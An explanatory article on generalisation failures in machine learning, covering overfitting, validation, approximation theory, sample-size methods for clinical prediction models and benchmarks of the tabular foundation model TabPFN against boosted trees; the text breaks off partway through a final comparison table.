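# When machine-learning models fail to generalise: small samples, inputs outside the training range, and tasks with several right answers

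## What a trained model assumes about its task

A learned function approximator, usually just called a model, is fitted to example pairs of inputs and outputs so that it can return an output for any new input. Lenders use such models to estimate the risk of a loan, hospitals use them to read scans, and the large language models behind chatbots are also of this kind. How well a model works on a given task depends heavily on four assumptions: that there are enough examples, that new inputs resemble the old ones, that each input has one right answer, and that the parts of an answer can safely be predicted separately. If any of these is false, a model can fit its examples closely and still fail in use.

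### Supervised learning

Supervised learning means fitting a model to examples that come with their right answers. Suppose an estate agent has records of 500 house sales. Each record lists the house's floor area, number of bedrooms, age and distance to the nearest station, along with its sale price. The first four numbers are the input, and the price is the output. The agent wants a rule that estimates the sale price of an unsold house from the same four inputs.

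To fit such a rule, the agent first needs a loss, which measures how bad an error in the predicted price is. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual prices, so an error of €20,000 counts four times as much as an error of €10,000. Absolute loss is the size of the difference, so the larger error counts only twice as much. Under squared loss, the best possible prediction is the conditional mean, which is the average price of all houses with the same four numbers. Under absolute loss, it is the median price of those houses.

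Neither loss suits every purpose. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, and a missed fire costs the full value of the house. The alarm should therefore ring whenever the chance of a fire is above roughly 1 in 1,500. Under a loss that counted both mistakes equally, it would ring only if a fire was more likely than not.

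The model itself contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the simplest case the price is *a* times the floor area plus *b*, and *a* and *b* are the parameters. Fitting means changing the parameters until the average loss over the sample stops falling. For *n* examples with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$, a model $f$ and a loss $L$, that average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

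The empirical risk, or training error, is the average loss on the training data. The agent cares instead about the expected loss on houses that will come up for sale later, which nobody can compute in advance.

### The main kinds of model

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree that predicts house prices, the first question might be whether the floor area is above 120 square metres and, if so, the next might be whether the station is less than a kilometre away. Each path ends in a leaf, where the prediction is the average price of the training houses that reached it. At each branch, the fitting procedure picks the question that lowers the loss most.

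A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often several hundred. The training procedure fits each tree to its own random resample of the records and considers only a random subset of the columns at each branch. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Boosting instead builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree, usually a small one, to the errors left by the earlier trees. The final prediction is the sum of all the trees' predictions.

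A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation. A common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The nonlinear step is essential. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that without it, a stack of layers reduces to a single weighted sum. The usual training method, gradient descent, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

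A language model is nearly always a large neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. During training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further on good answers and on rewards for good results, but it still produces its output token by token.

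### Training error and held-out error

A low training error is weak evidence that a model will do well on new cases. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule prices a house by finding the most similar house in the records and returning that house's price. Each of the 500 houses in the records is its own closest match, so the training error is zero even if the prices are random numbers, as long as no two otherwise identical records have different prices.

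Real prices include a part that is close to random. Two buyers who want the same garden may bid each other up, and nothing in the four columns reflects it. A rule that reproduces the resulting price will predict too high a price for the next similar house. Overfitting means fitting such accidents, which do not recur in new data.

Seldin explains overfitting as a problem of selection. Suppose a coach chooses an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. The archers stand for the candidate rules in a flexible family of models, and the trial shot stands for the training sample. Adding rules makes the family more likely to contain a good one, but it also makes a bad one more likely to be chosen because it happens to fit the sample.

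For squared loss there is an exact version of this trade-off, which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, set out in their guide to testing. Take one particular input and imagine refitting the model on many fresh samples of the same size. The expected squared error at that input is the sum of three terms:

- the noise, meaning the spread of prices among houses with identical records;
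- the squared bias, where the bias is the gap between the true average price and the model's average prediction across the samples;
- the variance, which measures how much the prediction moves from one sample to the next.

A straight line tends to have high bias and low variance, and a deep tree the reverse. Overfitting shows up mainly as variance, which more data usually reduces. More data doesn't reduce the noise; only a new column that explains some of the spread would.

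The standard remedy for misleading training error is to hold some examples back. The agent sets 100 of the 500 sales aside, fits the model on the other 400 and computes its average loss on the 100. Since the fitted rule does not depend on those 100 sales, they are interchangeable with any new sales from the same source, and its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on new sales. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

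An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of all cases, a test on 100 held-out cases will typically give a figure between 7% and 13%. Reusing the held-out cases to choose between models also biases the estimate. If an agent tries twenty models and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error, that error is likely to be too low, because the model was chosen partly for its luck on those cases. The agent needs a further set of untouched sales to find out how good the chosen model is. Seldin warns that whether data count as a test set depends on how people use them, not on what they are called.

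The estimate also depends on the held-out cases coming from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. The training distribution is the process that produced the training examples, described as probabilities over inputs and outputs. A random split of old sales ensures that the held-out sales come from that distribution, but next year's sales may not. Where time matters, Seldin suggests keeping the examples in order and testing on the later ones, which gives some idea of how fast the distribution drifts.

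Baygin and colleagues add that the tester must decide what will be new. Their example is a set of 600 short segments of brain recordings (EEG) from 30 people. A random split puts segments from the same person in both the training and test sets, so the score measures how well the model handles new segments from people already in the data. If a clinic wants to use the model on new patients, the sample contains 30 independent cases, not 600, and all of a person's segments have to go in the same set. Repeating the random split a hundred times makes the score very stable, but it still doesn't measure how well the model handles new patients.

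### The universal approximation theorem

Neural networks come with a famous mathematical guarantee, and it is easy to read too much into it. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with a single layer of hidden units, each with an activation that goes from 0 to 1 as its input grows. Take any continuous function $g$ of $d$ variables on the unit cube, where every variable lies between 0 and 1, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Cybenko proved that there is a network $f$ of this kind with

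$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the cube.}$$

Later mathematicians extended the result to other bounded regions and to any continuous activation that is not a polynomial, ReLU included.

The case of one input variable shows why something like this holds. Zhao builds a staircase from units that switch from 0 to 1 at chosen points, each adding a step equal to the change in $g$ since the previous point. If $g$ never changes faster than a rate $\rho$, steps of width $\varepsilon/\rho$ keep the staircase within $\varepsilon$ of the curve, and about $\rho/\varepsilon$ units are enough.

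With $d$ inputs, the same construction needs on the order of $(\rho/\varepsilon)^d$ pieces. If 100 pieces are enough for one input, five inputs take ten billion. Accordingly, Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Functions with more structure can need far fewer units. Zhao presents a theorem of Barron's for functions that do not oscillate too rapidly, in which the average squared error falls in proportion to one over the number of units, without the need to fill a grid of pieces.

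Even when a good network exists, training may not find it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks of eight different widths on a smooth curve. The output of such a network is a chain of straight pieces, so one can calculate the smallest error that any chain with that many pieces could reach. Across all eight widths, the trained networks' errors were 1.3 to 14.9 times this minimum.

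The theorem also takes the function $g$ as given at every point, whereas a real training procedure has only some examples. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues kept a network at twelve hidden units and fitted it to the curve $y = x^2$ using different numbers of points. As the number of points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends the network made real use of rose only from 10 to 12. With 5 points, the network already had nearly all its bends but lacked the data to put them in the right places.

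Finally, the guarantee applies only inside the region. Two networks can agree to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere inside it and differ by any amount outside. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that ReLU networks can, under certain conditions, continue a linear relationship correctly beyond their training data. Such results come from studying how training behaves, not from the approximation theorem, but they show that *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that a network knows nothing beyond its data.

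### The four assumptions

The first assumption is that there are enough examples to distinguish the pattern from coincidences. Suppose the estate agent has 12 sales instead of 500, and the three most expensive houses happen to have blue front doors. If door colour is one of the columns, a flexible model may well predict higher prices for houses with blue doors.

New inputs also have to resemble the training inputs. The training range is the region of inputs that the training examples cover (statisticians call it the support), and extrapolation is prediction for an input outside it. An estate agent who fits a random forest to data on city flats and then uses it to price a farmhouse with ten hectares will get roughly the price of a large flat. Xu and colleagues mention a less obvious case, a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A camel in a meadow is outside that collection's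 range, even if the collection also includes meadows. Distribution shift is a wider term for any difference between the training distribution and the conditions of use, including a market in which the same houses now sell for less.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists three common problems: scarce data, changed conditions, and contaminated samples, in which measurements or labels are wrong. For example, a typist might drop a zero from a price. The agent has to look for such errors in the records themselves, because a held-out set from the same records contains the same mistakes.

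The third assumption is that each input has one right answer, because a function has a single value at each point. Many tasks have several. Suppose a restaurant uses squared loss to fit a model that suggests table times to guests, and half of its past bookings were for one o'clock and half for eight. The model will suggest the average, half past four, when the kitchen is shut. More bookings with the same split would not help, because the average would stay the same.

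The last assumption matters when the output has several parts, such as a translated sentence (Seldin's example) or a staff rota. A hospital could use past rotas to train a model that predicts each nurse's shift separately. Each entry might be the most likely one for that nurse, but the rota could still put five people on Monday night and nobody on Tuesday. The share of correct entries would barely reflect the problem. If each entry in a 40-entry rota independently had a 95% chance of being right, only about one rota in eight would have no mistakes.

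Each of these depends on the combination of model, data and intended use. Twelve sales may be enough to fit a straight line through floor area and price, but they are far too few for a deep tree with twenty columns. Recordings from 30 people may work well for a device that those people will wear, but badly for one on general sale. If the restaurant adds a column for lunch or dinner, the double answer largely disappears. A model that fills in the rota one shift at a time, with the earlier entries as part of its input, no longer treats the shifts as separate.

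## Estimating how much data a task needs

### What each parameter costs

For linear models, an exact formula gives the harm from having few examples. Suppose the estate agent predicts each price as a weighted sum of $p$ columns and fits the weights to $n$ sales by least squares, which means choosing the weights with the smallest average squared error. Suppose also that the true average price is such a weighted sum, that the columns have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, and that individual prices scatter around the average with variance $s^2$. On average, the fitted model's squared error on new sales will exceed this noise by

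$$\frac{s^2 p}{n-p-1}\qquad\text{for } n > p+1.$$

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give a short proof in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*. The errors in the fitted weights depend on the noise and on how much the columns vary in the sample. If a column barely varies, or always moves together with another, the sample provides little information about its weight. Averaged over all possible samples, each of the $p$ weights adds $s^2/(n-p-1)$ to the squared error.

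With ten columns, the excess is $10s^2$ at 12 sales, $1.11s^2$ at 20, $0.26s^2$ at 50 and $0.05s^2$ at 200. Badly estimated weights account for more than half of the model's total error at 20 sales and about a twentieth at 200.

Real columns are often harder to learn from than Gaussian ones. Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that, whatever the distribution of the columns, no fitting method can guarantee an excess below $s^2p/(n-p+1)$ for all possible true weights. For ten columns and 20 sales that limit is $0.91s^2$, so the Gaussian figure of $1.11s^2$ is close to the best case. When Sudjianto and Burakov simulated columns with more extreme values, the formula understated the error in small samples. Rare features make learning harder still. If one house in a hundred has a swimming pool, over a third of samples of 100 sales contain no pool, and the agent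 can't learn from those samples what a pool is worth.

Leaving out columns can therefore help, even if they affect the price. Suppose seven of the ten columns together explain only $0.1s^2$ of price variation that the other three miss. According to a second formula from Sudjianto and Burakov, the three-column model has the lower expected error with fewer than 81 sales, and the ten-column model does with more.

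Forests, boosted trees and neural networks have no fixed $p$ to put into these formulas. Fitting them also means finding the shape of each column's effect and the interactions, where the effect of one column depends on another (a garden may add more to the price of a family house than to that of a studio flat). Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, show how quickly the possibilities multiply. They took ten predictors of death in hospital, cut the continuous ones into five bands each and let every pair interact, which gave a regression with 320 parameters. In the least-squares formula with 1,000 examples, 320 parameters cost $0.47s^2$ and ten cost $0.01s^2$. A forest doesn't estimate all 320 separately, but it has to use the same examples to find out which ones matter. (Tabular foundation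 models, which are networks pretrained on very many other tables, don't have to start this search from nothing.)

### Ten events per variable

Most practical methods for choosing a sample size come from medicine, where the output is usually a yes-or-no event such as death within 30 days. The standard model there is logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs to estimate the log-odds of the event. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't.

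For decades, the usual rule was to collect at least ten events per variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) defines this ratio as the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller, divided by the number of parameters. Under this rule, a model with ten parameters needs at least 100 events, which means at least 2,000 patients if 5% of them have the event.

The evidence for requiring ten events per variable was always weak. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, reviewed three large simulation studies of the rule and found that only one supported it. In their own simulations, the problems blamed on too few events per variable also depended on other factors, such as the total number of patients. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction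 Models*, list later recommendations of 5 to 20 events per variable. They object that the rule ignores how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome and to each other.

Some researchers still use the rule of ten events per variable, sometimes incorrectly. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* (2026) based its recruitment target on ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 of its 115 patients lost enough muscle to count as an event, which left three events for each of the model's six inputs. The paper acknowledges the mistake and calls the model exploratory.

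### The shrinkage criterion

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed choosing the sample size to limit overfitting. An overfitted risk model predicts high risks that are too high and low risks that are too low. To measure this, a researcher fits a logistic regression to new patients' outcomes, with the model's log-odds as the only input. The fitted weight is the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, and a slope of 0.9 means the log-odds should shrink by 10%.

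The formula starts from an approximation for this slope. Let $\Delta\chi^2$ be twice the gain in log-likelihood on the training data over a model that gives everyone the same risk. Adding $p$ useless predictors would raise this number by about $p$ through luck alone. The slope is therefore roughly the part of the gain that isn't luck, $1 - p/\Delta\chi^2$. The Cox–Snell $R^2$, a measure of fit for such models, is $1-e^{-\Delta\chi^2/n}$, so it rises with the gain per person. If $S$ is the lowest acceptable slope and $R^2$ is the fit expected on new patients, the fit on the training data will be about $R^2/S$. Solving for $n$ gives

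$$n=\frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-R^2/S\right)}.$$

A model with ten parameters, the usual $S = 0.9$ and an $R^2$ of 0.1 needs about 849 people, because $R^2/S$ is 0.111, the logarithm is −0.1178 and the denominator is 0.01178. If the predictors are weaker and $R^2$ is 0.05, it needs about 1,750 people. If $R^2$ is 0.2, it needs about 400. Keeping $R^2$ at 0.1 but raising $S$ to 0.95 increases $n$ to about 1,800.

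A researcher has to supply $R^2$ before collecting any data. Earlier studies of similar patients are the best source, but they often don't report it. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse* (2021), a study of depression, found no earlier value and used a recommended cautious default, 15% of the highest $R^2$ possible given how common the outcome is. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (2021) reports that with ten predictors, this default gives a sample size of 898 people if 20% have the outcome and 749 if half do.

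The full method adds two criteria. One limits the difference between the $R^2$ on the training data and the value expected on new patients, and the other requires a precise estimate of the overall risk. Each of the three criteria gives a minimum sample size, and the researcher uses the largest. In an example in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023), a model with 19 parameters and a high expected $R^2$ of 0.356 requires 378, 488 and 232 people under the three criteria, so the study needs 488. This sample gives fewer than five events per parameter, less than half of what the old rule would require.

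The count $p$ has to include every parameter the researcher considers, not just those in the final model, because trying more predictors makes it more likely that one will appear useful by chance. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) counted all 32 candidate parameters before selecting any and arrived at a minimum sample size of 1,756 people.

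Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, identify two weaknesses in the formula. The first is that it can give too small a sample size for models that rank patients well. The approximation behind it works best when predicted risks don't vary much, and a strong model spreads them widely. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, or C-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event got a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The sample size may need to rise by 20% at an AUC of 0.8, by 50% at 0.85 and by 100% at 0.9.

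The second weakness, which is more general, is that the formula aims at an average slope of 0.9 over all the samples a researcher might have drawn, but the researcher gets only one. Pavlou and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples for each of several model sizes, with an AUC of 0.7 and an event rate of 10%, and counted a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 as acceptable. When the samples were large enough for a typical slope of 0.9, 73% produced an acceptable model with twelve predictors, but only 54% did with four. The required $n$ grows in proportion to $p$, so a model with few predictors gets a small sample, and chance affects its slope more. Getting an acceptable slope 80% of the time took 2.7 times as many people with four predictors, but hardly any more with 18 or more.

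### Learning curves from a pilot sample

The calculations so far are for regression models. For any other kind of model, a researcher with some data can measure a learning curve, which is a plot of performance on new data against the number of training examples. Zaloumis, Rajasekhar and Simpson (2025), in *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size*, explain the procedure:

1. Set some of the data aside as a test set.
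2. Train the model on a small random part of the rest, then on larger and larger parts.
3. At each size, compute the error on the training examples and on the test set.
4. Repeat with different test sets, and plot the averages and the spread.

If the training and test errors are both high and close together, the model is too simple, and more examples will help little. If the training error is far below the test error, the model is overfitting, and more examples will probably help.

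One example is a planned study that would use gene activity in malaria parasites to predict which infections respond slowly to treatment. The simulated data for it covered 1,043 patients with 5,061 gene measurements each, only five of which were related to the outcome. With 20 training examples, the average error was 40% for a random forest and 46% for a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. Guessing would give 50%. With 835 examples, the errors fell to 25% and 17%.

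The figures reported by Zaloumis and colleagues leave some doubt about their conclusion that more than 835 examples would bring little improvement. At 835 examples, the support vector machine's training error was only 3%, and by their own rule such a gap between training error and error on unseen examples suggests that more data would help. The last step on the curve, from 640 to 835 examples, is also too short to show much. The previous step, a doubling from 320 to 640, lowered the error from 20% to 16%.

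The example also shows why the fourth step matters. On a single split of the data, the support vector machine's error rose from 28% with 80 examples to 38% with 160, so more data seemed to make it worse. Averaged over five splits, its error fell from 31% to 24%.

To estimate performance with more data than the pilot had, researchers usually fit a curve such as $c - an^{-b}$, where $n$ is the sample size and $c$ is the score the model would reach with unlimited data. Halving the remaining distance to $c$ takes four times as much data if $b$ is 0.5, but sixteen times as much if $b$ is 0.25. A small pilot may not provide enough data to distinguish these two values. Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that such extrapolations have had mixed accuracy, and that adding similar data from elsewhere has improved them.

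### Simulation

A researcher without a pilot sample can use artificial data instead. Shamsutdinova and colleagues wrote *pmsims*, a free package for the statistical language R, to do this. The user specifies the type of outcome, the number of useful and useless predictors, the model, the performance measure, the score expected with very large samples and the largest acceptable shortfall from that score. The package adjusts its artificial data until the model reaches the expected score on large samples. It then generates many samples of different sizes, trains the model on each and tests it on fresh artificial data. To save computing time, it concentrates on sizes near the likely answer. By default it returns the smallest size at which 80% of the trained models are good enough, which accounts for the variation between samples that Pavlou and colleagues found.

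The estimated sample size depends on the artificial data. For three medical examples, Shamsutdinova and colleagues collected estimates from eight sources, including packages, formulas and published simulations. The first example had ten predictors, an event rate of 6.3% and an AUC of 0.82, and the estimates for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 people. Much, but not all, of that range comes from different targets. For the same target, a calibration slope of 0.9 with high probability, *pmsims* gave 3,510 people and another simulation package, *samplesizedev*, gave 940. The two packages were much closer in the other two examples, at 4,198 against 5,047 and 1,439 against 1,857. Estimates for machine-learning models were typically five to ten times those for logistic regression.

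### Sample sizes measured on clinical tables

Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, measured learning curves on 16 medical datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, each containing 70,000 to 1,000,000 records. Eight were artificial enlargements of smaller real datasets. At each sample size, they drew ten random samples, computed the AUC on held-out parts of each and averaged the results. They called a model stable at the smallest sample size where its AUC came within 0.02 of its AUC on the full dataset.

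| Model | Median size for stability | Range over the 16 datasets | Average events per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 204 to about 6,800 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250 to 140,499 | 231 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 9,960 | 960 to 65,556 | 205 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,824 to 180,835 | 342 |

The ranges are too wide for the medians to be much use in planning a particular study. Rare outcomes raised the required size for all four models. Complicated relationships raised it for every model except logistic regression, which can't represent them. On the three datasets where boosting beat logistic regression by at least 0.05 in AUC, the three models other than logistic regression needed roughly 3 to 12 times as many records, other things being equal.

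In the table, "stable" means close to the model's own best score, which may be much better or worse than another model's. The table therefore doesn't show that a neural network is worth using only above 12,000 records. On a breast tumour dataset, logistic regression was stable at 558 records, but its AUC never got above about 0.68. The forest needed 17,383 records to be stable, and by then its AUC was about 0.76, so it must have overtaken logistic regression with far fewer records. On one of the heart disease datasets, the forest needed 16,355 records and still ended up slightly below logistic regression, at 0.801 against 0.809, so more data would not have made it the better choice.

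Silvey and Liu also left the models at or near their default settings. They note that, when tuned, random forests and boosted trees can beat regression even on fewer than 5,000 records. Their neural network had one layer of 20 units and made ten passes through the data. With a few hundred records, ten passes give few weight updates, so too little training may explain some of the network's poor results on small datasets.

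### Tree ensembles

Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues used a stricter test. They fitted a model to the records of all 217,216 patients in a dataset of people admitted with a heart attack or related condition, 6.3% of whom died in hospital. They treated the model's predicted risks as the truth and generated new outcomes from them, so that they could compare any model's predictions with known probabilities. They then trained models on samples of various sizes, starting from the sizes that a formula for logistic regression recommends for a given average error in the predicted risk. For an average error of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 1,182 patients.

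When the true risks came from a logistic regression, logistic regression met the 2-point target with an error of 1.6 points, but boosting missed it with an error of 2.8 points, as did a random forest with 3.6. Even when the true risks came from a boosted model, boosting needed about twice the recommended sample size to meet the 2-point target and about 3.5 times the recommended size to meet a 1-point target.

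The case with 320 parameters is more informative for someone choosing between models, because neither model matched the true one. At 1,182 patients, logistic regression was slightly more accurate, with an error of 2.8 points against 3.1 for boosting. At 4,225 patients, their errors were equal. At 15,105, boosting was more accurate, with an error of 2.15 points against 2.35. Logistic regression had nearly stopped improving because it could not represent the interactions, while boosting was still improving.

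Forests did badly throughout and missed the targets even with more than twelve times the recommended data. These results probably exaggerate their weakness. The forest's risk for a patient was the share of trees that predicted death, and because so few patients died, most predicted risks were exactly zero. When a forest was also used to generate the true risks, those risks were its predictions for the patients it had been trained on. They ranked the simulated outcomes with an AUC of 0.96, against 0.86 for the risks from logistic regression, so they probably reflected a good deal of chance variation that no new model could recover.

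A second dataset, of 54,081 heart failure patients, had 17 predictors, but the researchers counted 44 parameters when they computed the recommended sample sizes because they allowed for curved effects. At the resulting size, boosting met two of the three targets when the true risks came from a boosted model. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues therefore suggest counting curves and interactions as parameters in the regression formula when planning to use boosting.

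*Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Riley method greatly overestimates how much data tree ensembles need. The researchers drew 2,300 samples from each of 13 large health datasets and trained and tuned forests and two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and LightGBM. On a COVID-19 dataset, LightGBM needed 670 records to reach their target with 80% certainty, while the Riley method gave an estimate of 19,168. For a Canadian health survey, the figures were 100 and 3,667.

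The disagreement is mostly about the target. In their main results, Mitsakakis and colleagues count a model as good enough if it reaches 85% of the AUC that the full dataset allows. If the full data give 0.80, 0.68 is enough. Guessing gives 0.5, so a model at 0.68 has lost 40% of the full-data model's advantage over guessing. If the full data give less than 0.588, guessing meets the target. The target also doesn't measure the accuracy of the predicted risks, which the Riley criterion is meant to protect. A few hundred records may be enough for a rough ranking, but these results don't show that they are enough for usable probabilities.

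Mitsakakis and colleagues also built a calculator that estimates the required sample size from the balance of the outcome, the number of parameters and how evenly the values of each predictor are spread. They tested it on each dataset after fitting it to the other twelve. For the 85% target with 80% certainty, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 for forests, 3 for LightGBM and 5 for XGBoost.

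For comparison, Mitsakakis and colleagues put their datasets into the equations that Silvey and Liu had derived from 16 tables, and got random forest sample sizes as large as $10^{52}$. The equation as Silvey and Liu describe it can't produce numbers that large, because its maximum for a random forest is about 330,000. One of its inputs is a one or a zero for whether the data contain complicated relationships, and Mitsakakis and colleagues most likely entered the difference in AUC points instead.

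## Choosing and testing a model when data are few

### Why assumptions matter more in small samples

Suppose the estate agent wants to know the average price per square metre on one street, and the only three sales there average €5,000. The city's average is €4,000. Street averages typically differ from it by €300, and single sales typically differ from their street's average by €900. If both spreads are Gaussian, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average of the street's sales and the city figure. The sales get the weight

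$$\frac{n}{n+s^2/t^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of sales, $s$ is the €900 spread and $t$ is the €300 spread. Since $s^2/t^2$ is 9, three sales get a weight of one quarter, and the estimate is €4,250. With 81 sales at the same average, the weight would be 0.9 and the estimate €4,900.

The city figures are assumptions that the agent makes before looking at the street. Their weight is three quarters when there are three sales and a tenth when there are 81, so wrong assumptions do more harm in small samples. If the street is in a resort where prices average €6,000, three typical sales give an estimate of €4,500, and 81 give €5,800.

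### What each kind of model assumes

Penalised regression adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. In ridge regression, the penalty is a constant times the sum of the squared weights. This amounts to assuming that each column has a straight-line effect and that most effects are small. Firth's penalty, a milder one for logistic regression, helps when events are rare. It keeps the weights finite even when some combination of columns happens to separate all the patients who died from all who survived. Ordinary logistic regression has no best weights in that case, because larger ones always fit better.

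Forests and boosted trees assume much less than logistic regression about the shape of each effect, which is why they needed several times as much data in Silvey and Liu's measurements. An analyst can add assumptions by allowing only shallow trees with many examples in each leaf. A neural network trained from scratch has to learn everything from the table, so it is rarely a good first choice for a few hundred rows.

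When the data are images or text, a pretrained network can make up for a small sample. A clinic with 200 skin photographs can pass them through a network already trained on millions of images, keep its weights fixed, and use its output as columns in a penalised regression. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which develops models for tables, a fixed network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a standard statistical method condenses the list to 30 columns. This approach assumes that the features that distinguish ordinary images are also useful for the new ones.

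Tables are harder to pretrain on because the third column may be a patient's age in one table and a building's floor area in another. Tabular foundation models avoid this problem by learning how to draw conclusions from a table, whatever its columns mean.

### How TabPFN works

The best-known tabular foundation model is TabPFN. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, explain the principle, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the version of May 2026. The procedure has four steps:

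1. A program simulates a table. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects, gives the starting variables random values, and computes every other variable from its causes using randomly chosen functions and noise. Some of the variables become columns, and one becomes the target.
2. The program hides the target in some of the rows.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, receives the whole table and outputs probabilities for the hidden values. Training adjusts its weights to make the true values more probable, and repeats this over millions of simulated tables.
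4. The user supplies a real table, with known targets in the old rows and none in the new ones. The network predicts the missing targets in a single pass, without any change to its weights.

The table thus works like the prompt of a language model. If $\phi$ stands for a mechanism that the simulator might have used and $D$ for the rows with known targets, the ideal prediction for a new row $x$ is

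$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi .$$

This is an average over all possible mechanisms, weighted by how plausible each is given $D$. The street estimate above is a simple case of the same formula. TabPFN approximates this average without computing the integral, because its training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in simulated tables with the same visible rows.

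TabPFN-3 first summarises each column, then compresses each row into a fixed-length list of numbers, and then compares the new row with the training rows. For a yes-or-no target, the predicted probability is a weighted vote of the training rows, with the most similar rows counting most. This resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, except that pretraining determines what counts as similar. By default, the program averages eight such predictions, each made with the columns in a different order or on a different scale.

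Tabular foundation models can perform almost as well with far fewer layers. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half the layers in each of eight such models with a single linear map. The median loss in AUC across 163 datasets was at most 0.002 for every model. On a set of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 lost 0.009 in AUC when it kept only one of its main blocks. It also needed only a sixth of the memory, which could matter to a hospital that has to run the model on its own computers.

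All this assumes that the user's table resembles the simulated ones. Baesens and colleagues point out that if loan defaults arise in ways the simulator rarely produces, the predictions can be less accurate and less well calibrated.

### Accuracy compared with boosted trees

In Prior Labs' own tests, TabPFN-3 did better than any other single-pass model on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows. It beat tuned versions of the three main boosting programs, CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost, in about 80% of comparisons. Prior Labs also tested it on six datasets, mostly from biology and medicine, that each had 102 to 322 examples and more than 1,100 columns. It again had the best score, but only when it averaged 32 predictions instead of eight. When both versions averaged the same number of predictions, an earlier TabPFN was sometimes slightly better.

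Baesens and colleagues, who work mostly at universities, independently tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. They used the AUC to measure how well each method ranked borrowers by their risk of not repaying. They tuned the conventional models but left the foundation models at their default settings. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional model.

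TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost is small but fairly consistent. TabPFN-3 had the highest AUC of all 33 methods in 25 of the 70 test folds, and CatBoost had the highest in 4. In a Bayesian analysis, the probability that TabPFN-3 is better by more than 0.01 was 57%, and the probability that the two are practically equivalent was 43%. The gap was wider for predicting what share of a defaulted loan the bank will lose, where TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation and CatBoost explained 49%.

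These results apply only to the newest tabular foundation models. The original TabPFN had an AUC of 0.703, below logistic regression's 0.715, and Mitra, a rival model, was the worst of 27 methods at predicting losses.

The lead does grow as samples shrink. Baesens and colleagues cut nine of the loan datasets to various sizes and repeated the comparison with all models at their default settings:

| Task and sample size | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Regression |
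|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 750 loans (AUC) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Default, 30,000 loans (AUC) | 0.763 | 0.754 | – |
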